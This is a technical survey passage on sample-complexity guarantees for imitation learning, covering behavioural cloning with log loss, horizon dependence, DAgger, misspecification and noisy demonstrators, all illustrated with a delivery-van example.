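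If both policies depend only on the current state, equal occupancy measures imply identical distributions over runs, because each action probability is the frequency of the state-action pair divided by the frequency of the state. Nearly equal occupancy measures don't guarantee nearly identical distributions over runs. At the endlessly repeated crossroads, where the van turns right with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7, the occupancy measures are 0.10 apart for every γ, but with γ = 0.99 the distributions over randomly ending trips are about 0.6 apart.

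For safety, it matters whether an event permanently changes the van's state. If a crash puts the van in a "crashed" state for good, that state's weight in the occupancy measure is the probability that the van crashes before the trip ends, so an occupancy gap of η limits the difference in crash probability to η. Running a red light causes no permanent change of state. The occupancy measure limits how many red lights the van runs on average, but the same average could come from one offence on many trips or many offences on a few.

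### Long-run frequencies and mixing time

Without discounting, 1/(1−γ) is infinite, so something else has to limit the effect of an error. Ciosek uses the mixing time τ, the number of steps after which the demonstrator's distribution over states is within 0.25 in TV of its long-run distribution, from any starting state. If τ is small, the effects of an error fade quickly.

The learner in Ciosek's theorem gets a reward of 1 for each state-action pair that appears in the recordings and 0 for any other, and maximises this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. With enough recordings, the demonstrator would earn 1−κ per step for some small κ, so the best imitator earns at least as much. It therefore departs from the recorded actions on at most a fraction κ of its steps. Each departure can lose the reward of that step and of roughly 4τ further steps while the process settles again, so the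 loss per step is at most κ(1 + 4τ).

The theorem puts the long-run state-action frequencies within η of each other in TV, with probability at least 1−δ, if the recordings contain at least

N = max{800·|S|, 450·ln(2/δ)} × τ³ / η²

steps, where |S| is the number of states. For 1,000 states, a mixing time of 10, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 80 billion steps. That is an enormous requirement for copying a deterministic policy, which has only 1,000 choices to learn. In Ciosek's experiments on four simulated robots, the method worked well with 16 recorded episodes, though these tasks had continuous states and needed a modified reward that the theorem does not cover.

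The demonstrator must be deterministic. At a crossroads where the driver sometimes turns left and sometimes right, both turns appear in the recordings, so both earn a reward of 1. A van that always turns right therefore earns the maximum reward, even though its per-step gap is 0.3. No other fixed reward would solve this problem, because some deterministic policy is optimal for any fixed reward.

### Assumptions about the environment instead of the demonstrator

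Guarantees for cloning usually assume realizability, meaning that the expert's policy is among the candidate policies, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Human drivers, for example, may be moody, inconsistent or influenced by things the recordings omit, so a set of candidates that contains their policy might have to be huge. Moulin and colleagues avoid the assumption with an offline method called SPOIL.

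SPOIL relies on the fact that the imitator's regret, divided by the effective horizon, equals the average difference between the total reward it would expect after the demonstrator's action and after an action of its own. This average is over the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which involves only states the demonstrator visited, so the learner needs no interaction. Because the imitator's true value function is unknown, SPOIL searches a set of candidate value functions for the one that gives the largest average difference, then shifts the imitator's probabilities towards the actions to which that candidate assigns higher values. Repeating these two steps many times limits regret under every candidate, including the true value function.

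The guarantee requires every policy's value function to be a weighted sum of d known features. To bring the average reward per step within a constant times ε of the demonstrator's, SPOIL needs on the order of d/((1−γ)²ε²) state-action pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. With seven features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is about 7 million. For more general value functions, the number of pairs becomes 1/((1−γ)⁴ε⁴) times logarithmic measures of the number of actions and the variety of value functions. With the same γ and ε, the first factor alone is a trillion, and the algorithm may also be too slow to run.

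The seven features come from an experiment by Moulin and colleagues in a random environment with 500 states and 1,000 actions. SPOIL copied both a simple demonstrator and one that used a three-layer neural network. Cloning did much worse on the second, even though its candidate policies included the demonstrator's. The environment was far simpler than the set of candidate policies, which favoured SPOIL, and the researchers note that the reverse is not unusual. SPOIL's guarantee also covers only reward, so its policy may differ from the demonstrator's where the difference doesn't affect reward.

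### What interaction can and cannot replace

Some recordings contain no actions, such as a video that shows a car's movements but not the driver's controls. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) study this case in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. Their learner receives only features of the demonstrator's situations and must find by trial and error which actions lead to those situations. After each step, its run restarts with probability 1−γ.

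They assume that the environment's transition probabilities and rewards are linear in d known features. To bring total discounted regret below ε, the learner needs on the order of W²H²/ε² samples from the demonstrator, where H is the effective horizon and W is a limit on the size of the reward weights. It also needs about d³H^4.5/ε² runs of its own, again ignoring logarithms. With W = 1, d = 7, H = 100 and ε = 10, these expressions give 100 samples and 3.4 billion runs.

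The first count is optimal up to logarithmic factors, since the researchers prove that no algorithm can use fewer samples, even with unlimited interaction. For the runs, they prove only that an algorithm needs on the order of dH²/ε², which is 700 here, so the true requirement could lie anywhere between 700 and 3.4 billion. Some runs are necessary even if the learner knows exactly where the demonstrator goes. The researchers also argue that restarts are necessary for this goal without strong assumptions about the environment, so the method does not suit a van that gets only one run.

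When the recordings do include actions, interaction has a narrower use. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) analyse a learner that builds a model of the environment from its own runs. The learner repeatedly looks for a reward under which the demonstrator outperforms it, then plans a better policy in an optimistic version of the model. They use fixed-length episodes rather than discounting, with a total reward between 0 and 1. The learner's candidates must include the true reward, the environment's dynamics and the optimal policy.

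Their bounds are "second-order", meaning that they depend on the variance of the total reward. To reach regret ε, the learner needs about σ_E²·ln|R|/ε² demonstrations, where σ_E² is the variance under the demonstrator and |R| is the number of candidate rewards. With a million candidate rewards and ε = 0.01, this is about 35,000 demonstrations if the demonstrator earns 1 on half of its runs and 0 on the rest (a variance of 0.25), but about 350 if its total reward has a standard deviation of 0.05. The episode length appears in the bounds only inside logarithms.

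Cloning with the logarithmic loss requires no interaction and has a bound of the same form, with the number of candidate policies in place of the number of candidate rewards. On these bounds, interaction saves demonstrations only when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. Interaction requires about σ²·d_E·ln|P|/ε² runs, where σ² is a variance of total reward, |P| is the number of candidate models of the environment and d_E measures how hard they are to tell apart.

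Li and colleagues prove that any method needs at least σ_E²/ε² demonstrations, so only the factor ln|R| remains open. They also call their use of interaction near-optimal, but this holds only when demonstrations are few, because their lower bound on the number of runs contains a factor of e^(−N) for N demonstrations, which is already below 0.00005 at N = 10.

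## How many demonstrations supervised copying needs

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that behavioural cloning often does not need more demonstrations as runs get longer, provided the total reward stays within a fixed range R. The standard analysis had long implied otherwise. If the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, the number of demonstrations needed depends on R and the number of candidates, but not directly on the horizon H. The proof treats each recorded run as one observation instead of H separate ones.

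### Fitting whole runs

The analysis concerns cloning with the logarithmic loss, or log loss. A candidate policy's loss on each recorded action is ln(1/p), where p is the probability it assigned to that action. A candidate that assigned the driver's right turn a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and one that assigned it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Cloning picks the candidate with the lowest total loss over all the recordings.

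Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so cloning with log loss picks the candidate policy that gives the recorded actions the highest joint probability. The probability of a whole run also includes factors from the environment, but these are the same for every candidate. The chosen policy is therefore the one under which the recorded runs were most likely, which makes this method maximum likelihood estimation.

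Suppose there are n recorded runs and a finite set Π of candidates that includes the driver's policy. Let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between the van's distribution over whole runs and the driver's. With probability at least 1−δ,

D² ≤ 2 × ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

The proof starts from the probability a candidate policy gives a run recorded from the driver, divided by the probability the driver's policy gives it. The square root of this ratio has expected value 1 − D²/2, the Hellinger affinity. Over n independent runs the affinities multiply, and their product is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, the candidate has at most this probability of fitting the recordings at least as well as the driver's own policy. If the candidate's D² exceeds the bound, that probability is below δ/|Π|, so the chance of selecting any such candidate is below δ.

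With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound on D² is 0.034. A billion candidates would raise it only to 0.047. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound because each run counts as one observation, whether it has 5 steps or 500.

The KL divergence would not work as well here because it can be infinite. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) also notes that for language models, the KL divergence between whole sequences generally grows with their length, even when the loss per token is modest.

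Neural networks have continuous weights, so there are infinitely many candidate policies. Foster and colleagues handle this by covering the set with finitely many representative policies, which must be spaced more finely for longer runs. For a simple family with d adjustable parameters, D² is then at most of order d·ln(Hn/δ)/n, so the bound depends on the horizon only logarithmically. For richer families, the horizon may matter more.

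### From distance to regret

Suppose now that the driver is deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same state. Let ρ be the probability that the van's program and the driver choose different actions at least once in a run. To measure ρ, either the driver can drive while an observer notes what the program would have done, or the van can drive while the driver sits in the passenger seat and notes any action they would not have taken.

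Both methods give the same ρ. In a run without disagreements, the actions are the same whoever is driving, so either method gives the run the same probability, which is the product of the environment's, the driver's and the van's factors. The total probability of such runs is 1−ρ. The proof can therefore switch between the driver's situations and the van's without loosening the bound, whereas the same step introduced a factor of H in the older analysis.

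Two more facts complete the argument. As in the coupling argument, only runs with a disagreement can lose reward, so regret is at most R × ρ. And every run in which the van departs has probability zero under the driver, so it adds its full probability to the squared Hellinger distance, which makes D² at least ρ. Together these give regret ≤ R × D². Foster and colleagues take a longer route through another distance and state the result with a larger constant:

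regret ≤ 4R × D².

Combining this with the guarantee for log loss gives the paper's final bound on regret, 8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n. For the million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, that bound is 0.14·R, compared with 0.034·R from the direct count.

The same inequality with TV in place of D² would be trivial, because regret is at most R × TV for any two policies. It would also give a weaker limit on regret, because maximum likelihood controls D², and the general conversion from D² to TV is TV ≤ √D². Because of the square root, halving the limit would take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The table shows the difference for a million candidates and δ = 0.05, with limits in multiples of R. A limit above 1 is uninformative.

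| Demonstrations | Published bound | R × D² | Through TV ≤ √D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.40 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.034 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.0034 | 0.058 |
| 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.00034 | 0.018 |

The square root is unnecessary for a deterministic driver because TV then equals ρ, which lies between D²/2 and D². Sriraman and colleagues recall that the Hellinger bound on regret is also tight, since for any two policies some reward function makes the regret match the bound up to a constant.

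### Two worst cases that exclude each other

The older analysis first bounds the van's average error per step, ε, by roughly ln(|Π|/δ)/n. It then bounds regret by R × H × ε. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, ε is at most 0.017, which gives a useless regret bound of 1.7·R. However, neither of the two bounds can be improved on its own.

The two bounds are tight in different situations. Suppose 1.7% of the van's 100-step runs contain a mistake. If the van is wrong at every step of those runs, ε is 0.017, but regret is at most 0.017·R because only 1.7% of runs go wrong. If it makes a single mistake in each of those runs, that mistake may lose all of R, but ε is then 0.00017, and R × H × ε is again 0.017·R. The older analysis combined the high error rate of the first case with the high loss per mistake of the second.

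When all the candidates are deterministic, training can count mistakes instead of using log loss, provided it gets the count to zero. A candidate that departs from the driver on a fraction ρ of runs matches all n recordings with probability (1−ρ)^n. So, with probability at least 1−δ, every candidate that matches all the recorded actions has ρ of at most ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues also prove a version of this result.

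Foster and colleagues argue that log loss is less sensitive to training that stops short of the minimum. An excess log loss of ε adds a constant times R × ε to the bound on regret, whereas an excess of ε in counted mistakes can add R × H × ε. But they measure log loss per run and mistakes per step, so the two excesses have different units. A log loss that is 0.001 too high at each step is 0.1 too high over a run of 100 steps, so the log loss bound also has a factor of H when the excess is measured per step. The clearer advantage of log loss is that it also works for demonstrators that choose at random.

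### Where the horizon returns

The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed to keep regret below a fixed amount grows with H, ignoring logarithmic factors. "Shared" means that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and "separate" means that each step has its own.

| Total reward | Deterministic, shared | Deterministic, separate | Random, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | no growth | H | no growth |
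| Up to 1 per step | H | H² | up to H² |

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H. With a million candidates, the published bound requires about 7,000 demonstrations to keep regret below 10 points over 500 steps, and about 14,000 over 1,000 steps. The required number does not grow with the number of steps if the goal is to keep regret below a fixed share of the possible reward.

No method can avoid this linear growth in general. Suppose one trip in 1,000 starts from a second depot, where the driver either always turns left or always turns right, and the van earns a reward of 1 for each step on which it copies the driver. With 1,000 recordings, the chance that none starts there is 37%. The learner must then guess the direction, and a wrong guess loses the reward for all H steps. The expected regret is 0.001 × 0.37 × 0.5 × H, or about 0.18 × H/1,000. Foster and colleagues use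 an example of this kind to prove that regret can be of order H/n for any learner, even one that may query the demonstrator during training.

Using separate parameters for each step increases the number of candidate policies. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4^100 deterministic policies that ignore time, and ln|Π| is 139. If the policy may change at each of 100 steps, ln|Π| is 13,863. To limit regret to 0.1·R, the published bound requires about 11,400 demonstrations in the first case and 1.1 million in the second. Most practical imitators share parameters across steps. A language model, for instance, applies the same weights at every position in the text.

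### What no learner can avoid with a finite table of states

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied the least favourable combination, with a separate policy for each step and a reward of up to 1 per step. Their setting is tabular, meaning the learner keeps a separate entry for each of finitely many states and assumes no similarity between them.

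If the driver is deterministic, cloning can go wrong only in a state that no recording reached at that step. A state that the driver reaches with probability p is missing from all N recordings with probability (1−p)^N, so it adds p(1−p)^N to the expected error, which is never more than 4/(9N). Adding up over |S| states gives an error of at most 4|S|/(9N) per step. The quadratic bound on regret then gives

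expected regret ≤ 4|S|H² / (9N).

With 100 states and 100 steps, this is 44 points out of a possible 100 after 10,000 demonstrations, and 4.4 after 100,000.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on |S|H²/N by more than a constant factor. In their example, each correct action leads to a freshly drawn state, many of the states are rare, and any wrong action ends all further reward. At every step, the learner may reach a state missing from the demonstrations. Queries do not help here, because the learner gets no more useful answers once it departs from the demonstrator's choices.

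Ross and Bagnell's earlier example showed that an imitator with a given error rate can have regret that grows quadratically, but it did not show that every learner must have that error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning achieves zero regret in that example after a single demonstration. One demonstration is also enough for the van at the motorway junction, since it shows that the driver takes the ring road.

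These limits are consistent with the horizon-free bound. The H² has one factor of H because total reward grows with the length of the run, and another because there is a new table of actions to learn at every step. Foster and colleagues' general bound gives the same H² in this setting, with an extra factor of the logarithm of the number of actions. For deterministic policies with shared linear parameters, Rajaraman and other co-authors had already obtained linear growth in H in 2021, using an algorithm designed for that case.

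A learner that knows how the environment responds to each action can do better. The 2020 paper's method, MIMIC-MD, splits the recordings into two halves and copies the driver wherever the first half shows what to do. For the remaining states, it picks actions so that runs passing through them visit each state and action about as often as such runs do in the second half. Up to constants, its regret for a deterministic driver is the smaller of H√(|S|/N) and |S|H^1.5/N. With 100 states, 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, the second expression is 1, compared with 10 for |S|H²/N. The paper's best lower bound, |S|H/N, is 0.1, so the optimal rate lay somewhere between that bound and MIMIC-MD's.

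### Demonstrators that choose at random

The probability of at least one disagreement is not a useful measure when the demonstrator's choices are random. Two drivers who each independently turn right with probability 0.7 disagree at 42% of crossroads on average, and at least once in ten crossroads with probability 0.996. The guarantee on D² still holds, but converting it to a bound on regret requires a different argument.

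That argument compares the value of each action with the value of the driver's average choice. Let the advantage of an action be the difference it makes to the driver's expected total reward. Along the driver's own runs, the advantages average to zero. Their expected squares, added up over the run, form a variance σ², which measures how much the driver's random choices affect the reward. The theorem of Foster and colleagues gives, for any small ε,

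regret ≤ √(6σ²D²) + C × R × ln(R/ε) × D² + ε,

where C is a constant they do not specify.

For any quantity that depends on the run, the expected values under the van and under the driver differ by at most √D² times a factor that depends on the quantity's typical size. The proof applies this inequality to the sum of the advantages, whose average over the van's runs is minus the regret. On the driver's runs this sum rarely exceeds a multiple of R, however long the run, but on the van's runs it might. The proof therefore stops adding once the sum gets too large, and the second term of the bound covers the runs in which that happens.

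Since D² shrinks like 1/n, the first term shrinks like 1/√n and usually dominates when there are many demonstrations. It is zero if the driver is deterministic, or if the driver's random choices don't affect the reward, such as a choice between two equally fast streets. The variance σ² never exceeds the variance of the total reward, so it does not grow with H when R is fixed.

The effect of σ² depends on how much reward is tied to each choice. Suppose a driver faces one junction, turns right with probability 0.7, and earns 100 points for a right turn and none for a left. Then σ² is 2,100. A van that copies the frequency in 1,000 recordings typically misestimates the probability by about 0.0145, which changes its expected reward by 1.45 points. Suppose instead that the driver passes 100 such junctions and earns 1 point for each right turn. Then σ² is only 21, and the expected reward of a van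 that uses one frequency for all the junctions is typically off by 0.145 points, because each recording contains 100 turns to learn from.

Foster and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable. With a reward of up to 1 per step, for any learner there is a problem on which its regret is at least a constant times √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8. In the worst case σ² is about H², and the number of demonstrations needed then grows with H² even if there are only two candidate policies. If no single action can change the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount, both σ² and the number of demonstrations needed grow no faster than H.

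This lower bound is consistent with the rate of |S|H²·ln(N)/N that Rajaraman and colleagues prove, which also holds for random demonstrators, because their result bounds regret averaged over all possible sets of recordings. In each recorded state, their learner plays each action as often as the demonstrator did, and it chooses uniformly in states it has not seen. At the single junction, the recorded frequency of right turns is too high about as often as it is too low, so the van earns more than the driver with some sets and less with others, and the average regret is zero. Someone with only one set of recordings cannot count on that cancellation. A bound that holds with high probability must cover the unlucky sets, which have regret of order 1/√n.

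Rajaraman and colleagues also explain why a proof based on per-step TV does not reach their faster average rate. Even in a single state, the TV distance between the recorded frequencies of |A| actions and their true probabilities shrinks only like √(|A|/N). TV counts every deviation as a loss, including those that raise the reward.

For a language model that earns one point for a correct answer, R is 1 and the bound does not explicitly depend on the length of the text. Foster and colleagues therefore expect errors that build up over long outputs to come from difficulty in learning the distribution well, due to factors such as the architecture, data or optimisation, rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. The theorem supports this only if D² stays small, and the policy for a longer task may be harder to learn.

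### Experiments on four tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the predictions by training imitators on runs of different lengths. In each task the demonstrator was a neural network, and the imitator had the same architecture but started from random weights, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy. They scaled rewards so that the demonstrator averaged at most 1 at every horizon.

| Task | What the agent does | Horizons | Most demonstrations | Effect of longer runs on regret |
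|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | makes a simulated figure walk | 50–500 | 500 | little or none |
| Beamrider | plays an Atari shooting game | 50–300 | 200 | slight fall |
| Car | avoids obstacles to reach a goal | 10–40 | 20,000 | slight rise |
| Dyck | completes a string of brackets | 10–40 | 10,000 | clear rise |

In Walker2d and Beamrider, the demonstrator was the same at every horizon, so longer runs did not make its policy more complex. Both demonstrators were deterministic because the researchers always used the mean or the most likely action. The theory gives only upper bounds, so the fall in Beamrider does not conflict with it. The researchers suggest that longer runs helped because they contain more examples. For the same number of demonstrations, runs of 300 steps provide six times as many state-action pairs as runs of 50.

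The Dyck task is named after a formal language of correctly matched brackets. The agent receives an unfinished string with three types of bracket and must complete it in exactly H symbols. For example, it could complete "([" in four symbols with "{}])". It earns 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on completions of length H and used it as the demonstrator.

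Regret rose with H in this task even though the imitator shared its parameters across steps and R was fixed. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the demonstrator's policy, which must track more brackets as the strings get longer. A more complex policy requires a larger set of candidates, which increases D² for the same number of demonstrations. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the norms (overall sizes) of the demonstrator network's weight matrices and took the logarithm. This measure grew with H much more in Dyck than in Car, and so did regret. The pattern fits their explanation, but it covers only four horizons per task, and weight size is an indirect sign of how hard a policy is to copy.

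The experiments also give little evidence that log loss itself matters. In Walker2d and Car, imitators trained to minimise the squared difference from the demonstrator's actions did about as well as those trained with log loss. In Beamrider, squared loss failed to train a useful imitator even with 500 demonstrations, but the researchers suspect a numerical problem or a poor choice of settings. Log loss did have one practical advantage in a Walker2d training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps, where the loss on held-out demonstrations predicted the imitator's reward well. Under squared loss, imitators with similar held-out losses earned quite different rewards. The estimated Hellinger distance predicted reward well under both losses.

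Walker2d is a weak test of the theorem because its actions are continuous. The demonstrator always applies one exact set of forces in a given state, and an imitator that draws from a smooth distribution has probability zero of matching it exactly. D² therefore stays at its maximum however much data there is, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that the log-loss guarantee is vacuous in such cases. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that dividing the actions into finitely many bins makes learning in this sense possible again. The flat curve for Walker2d is therefore evidence that cloning can work over long runs, but the theorem does not explain it.

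## Imperfect models, noisy demonstrators and the value of asking

The horizon-free guarantee for cloning assumes that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own and that the recordings show the behaviour the learner should copy. If either assumption fails, errors can again grow with the length of the run. One possible remedy is to let the imitator act during training and ask the demonstrator what it would have done.

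### Asking about the imitator's own situations

The best-known interactive method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in their paper on no-regret online learning. For the delivery van, it works as follows:

1. Fit a first policy to recordings of the driver.
2. Let the van drive with its current policy, and record the situations it meets.
3. Ask the driver what they would have done in each of these situations.
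4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, fit a new policy to the whole collection, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the learner keeps whichever policy does best on fresh situations. Unlike cloning, DAgger collects data about streets that the van reaches by mistake, so the van can learn to get back to the route.

How much this helps depends on how harmful a single mistake can be. Foster and colleagues define the recoverability parameter μ as the largest loss in expected reward that one departure from the demonstrator's choice can cause if the demonstrator makes every later choice. On the 100-step trip where a wrong turn leads onto a motorway with no exits, μ is 100. If an exit let the driver rejoin the route after two steps, μ would be 2.

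To bound the regret, imagine that the van and the driver share a trip. The van chooses the first k actions and the driver chooses the rest, so k = 0 is the driver's own trip and k = H is the van's. Raising k by one changes who makes a single choice. The van still makes all the choices before it and the driver all the choices after it, so the expected reward falls by at most μ times the probability that the two would choose differently at that point. Adding up the H changes gives

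regret ≤ μ × H × ε,

where ε is the van's average error rate in the situations its own driving leads to. With μ = 2, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.2. The older εT² bound, which uses the error rate in the driver's situations, gives 10.

DAgger can make this ε small because it trains on the situations the van itself encounters. If the demonstrator is deterministic and is one of |Π| candidates, DAgger's regret after n rounds is at most of order μH·ln|Π|/n.

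### Why asking often gains nothing

DAgger's bound was a clear improvement on the quadratic one, but the newer bound for cloning is of order R·ln|Π|/n. With rewards of up to 1 per step, R equals H. Ignoring constants, DAgger's bound is then smaller than cloning's only when μ is below 1, and it is twice as large when μ = 2.

A better way of asking would not remove this limit in general. In the earlier example, a few trips start from a second depot, where the driver always turns the same way. A single mistake there adds only 1 to the loss, so μ is 1, but a van that has not learned the direction may repeat the mistake at every step. The van can ask about the second depot only on trips that start there, and it cannot influence where trips start. Foster and colleagues' lower limit of order H/n on regret applies to interactive learners even when μ is 1 and the learner knows how the environment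 responds. Their limit for demonstrators that choose at random also covers interactive learners. So when the candidates include the demonstrator's policy, no interactive method can improve on cloning's guarantee for every set of candidates.

Interaction can still help with particular sets of policies. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, a version of DAgger replaces the factor R in cloning's bound with μ, up to a logarithmic factor. With R = 100 and μ = 2, DAgger needs about a fiftieth as many runs as cloning for the same guarantee. But most practical imitators share parameters across steps, so this gain is rarely available.

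Foster and colleagues also construct problems in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one, the demonstrator's first choice follows a complicated random pattern, but the right second choice is easy to learn. For example, a driver might pick the first street according to mood and habit, then make one simple turn to get back to the route. An offline learner has to reproduce the complicated pattern, because it may not know the right turn from a street the driver would not have picked. An interactive learner can take any first street and ask which turn comes next. DAgger therefore needs only a few rounds, while the number of recordings an offline learner needs grows with the complexity of the pattern.

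More detailed answers can also help. If the driver reports how bad the consequences of each possible turn would be, instead of only naming the best one, a learner can solve some problems in a few rounds where DAgger would need many. Adding the same reports to offline recordings does not give this advantage.

A learner may benefit from going where the demonstrator never goes. Suppose a notice in the depot office shows which way to turn at the second depot. The driver already knows the rule and never visits the office, so cloning and DAgger would both miss the notice. A learner that explored deliberately could find it. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are somewhat contrived.

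### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

The candidate policies often do not include the demonstrator's policy, which researchers call misspecification. For example, a small language model may be unable to reproduce the text of a large one, and a robot's camera may miss things that a human demonstrator sees.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of misspecification with an approximation ratio. Let D² again be the squared Hellinger distance between whole runs. A method has ratio C if, given unlimited data, its D² is at most C times that of the best candidate. Regret is then at most R√C times the best candidate's Hellinger distance.

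The ratio can be infinite for cloning with log loss. In the earlier side-street example, the van's policy has a D² of only about 0.01, but its log loss becomes infinite as soon as one recording includes the side street. Cloning then ranks the van's policy below any candidate that gives every recorded action a positive probability, even one that turns at random.

The ratio can grow with the horizon even if no candidate rules out any action. Suppose the driver is deterministic and 1% of 100-step trips have a diversion. Candidate A copies the driver perfectly on ordinary trips but gives each of the driver's actions a probability of 0.1 on diversion trips. Candidate B gives each of the driver's actions a probability of 0.98 on every trip.

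| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per trip | 2.30 | 2.02 |
| Probability of a trip without errors | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| D² | 0.02 | 1.27 |

Cloning picks B, although B's D² is 64 times as large as A's. A's errors all fall on a few trips, and log loss adds to the penalty at every step of a trip that has already gone wrong. If trips had 200 steps, diversions affected 0.5% of them and B's probability were 0.99, cloning would still pick B, and the ratio would be about 127.

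Changes to the loss can reduce the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues bring the ratio down to roughly H by mixing a little of the demonstrator's probability into each candidate's, which requires access to the demonstrator's probabilities. But they prove that no form of next-token prediction, which they define broadly as any method that minimises a sum of losses over individual steps, can do better than order H in general. Such a sum does not distinguish ten errors in one run from ten errors spread across ten runs, although the latter spoil ten times as many runs.

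The proof also covers a learner that knows the demonstrator's policy exactly up to the current step, as long as it fixes its own policy one step at a time without looking ahead. Some interactive methods work this way, so asking questions does not by itself avoid the barrier. The theorem concerns candidates with separate parameters for each step, and in the example used to prove it, the best candidate's D² is 2^(−H). For H = 100 that is less than 10^(−30), and a hundred times as much is still negligible. The theorem therefore establishes the ratio but does not show that every such method can have a large error. For ordinary log loss, the error can be large, as with candidates A and B.

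The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, achieves a constant ratio at any horizon. For each pair of candidates, it takes the ratio of the probabilities they give to each whole recorded run, converts this ratio into a score between −1 and 1, and averages the scores. It then chooses the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. Since no run can count for more than 1, the diversion trips cannot outweigh all the others. A beats B by an average of 0.45 per trip, so the ρ-estimator picks A.

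The drawback is the amount of computation. Comparing every pair of K candidates on n recordings of H steps takes on the order of K²nH operations, or 10^17 for a million candidates and 1,000 recordings of 100 steps. For neural networks, listing all the candidates is impossible, and searching for the one that does best against its strongest rival is much harder than minimising a single loss.

Rohatgi and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can match the ρ-estimator. They study simple language models that choose each token using a weighted sum of fixed features. Cloning is computationally easy for these models. But under the standard cryptographic assumption that recovering a hidden parity rule from noisy examples is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant ratio for them, or even one that grows very slowly with H. A ratio such as √H might still be possible.

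A learner can compromise between the two methods by dividing each run into blocks of K steps and applying a version of the ρ-estimator to each block. For models with two possible tokens, this gives a ratio of order H/K in time that is polynomial for any fixed K but rises steeply with K. With H = 1,000 and K = 10, the ratio is of order 100 instead of 1,000, but the running time is already around e^100, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent.

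### Experiments with partly hidden states

In Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment, where the imitator had the same architecture as the demonstrator, longer runs had little effect on regret. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues ran similar experiments in which the imitator had less information than the demonstrator. The demonstrators knew the full physical state of the simulated walker, dog or humanoid they controlled, but the imitators received only the three most recent observations, which did not always reveal that state.

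The researchers varied the length of the runs from 50 to 450 steps and scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. Cloning's shortfall grew strongly with the length of the run, while DAgger's grew less, probably because DAgger could recover from mistakes. Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of horizon dependence in cloning than a shortage of data. Their evidence is indirect because it relies on a comparison with Foster and colleagues' experiments, which used different tasks and demonstrators. A more direct test would vary only the degree of misspecification.

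Asking during training cannot make up for information that the imitator lacks when it acts. Song and colleagues analyse a model in which each observation may be misleading with probability δ. If the hidden state changes at random at every step, earlier observations don't help to identify the current state. In the worst case, every policy based on observations has a trajectory gap of at least order δH over H steps, until this lower bound levels off at a constant. With δ = 0.001, the gap can be substantial after 1,000 steps. If the state changes predictably, an imitator that uses the whole history can in principle keep the gap to order δ at any horizon.

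### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Recordings can also contain mistakes that the learner should not copy. In the model of Sriraman and colleagues, noise has probability η of replacing the demonstrator's intended choice at each step. The learner sees the noisy choices but has to match the demonstrator's noise-free policy.

Suppose the learner knows η and how the noise chooses its actions. It can then look for the candidate that would best explain the recordings once the noise is added. If all the candidates are deterministic, the squared Hellinger distance from the clean demonstrator is at most a constant times

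(1+η) × (1−η)^(−H−2) × ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

Without noise, only the last factor remains. With η = 0.01 and H = 1,000, the noise multiplies the bound, and so the number of recordings needed, by about 23,900. With H = 100, the multiplier is only 2.8, because the growth is severe only when η is well above 1/H.

The exponential comes from cases like a route with 1,000 junctions, where any wrong turn takes the driver onto unrelated streets for the rest of the trip. Only about one recording in 23,000 reaches the last junction, so a learner may need tens of thousands of recordings to see it even once.

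Sriraman and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable for offline learners. They describe their upper bound as tight, but their lower bound has an extra factor of η. In this example, the true worst-case multiplier relative to clean recordings could therefore be anywhere from about 234 to 23,900, ignoring constants.

Asking the driver avoids this problem because a wrong answer does not move the van. Once the van has learned the first 999 junctions, it reaches the last one on every trip, and the driver's answer there is right at least 99% of the time. The theorem for interactive learning compares the driver's noisy answers with the learner's predictions of them along the van's own runs. Multiplying by a constant times (1+η)/(1−η)² converts this comparison into a distance from the clean demonstrator. For η = 0.01, that ratio is 1.03 at any horizon.

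The learner still has to make good predictions along its own runs. Sriraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called NAIL, which gives each candidate a weight and drives the van with the weighted mixture. After each run, it raises the relative weights of the candidates that best predicted the driver's answers. To bring the expected squared Hellinger distance below ε, it needs on the order of H²·ln|Π|/((1−η)²ε²) runs. This bound also applies to demonstrators that choose at random.

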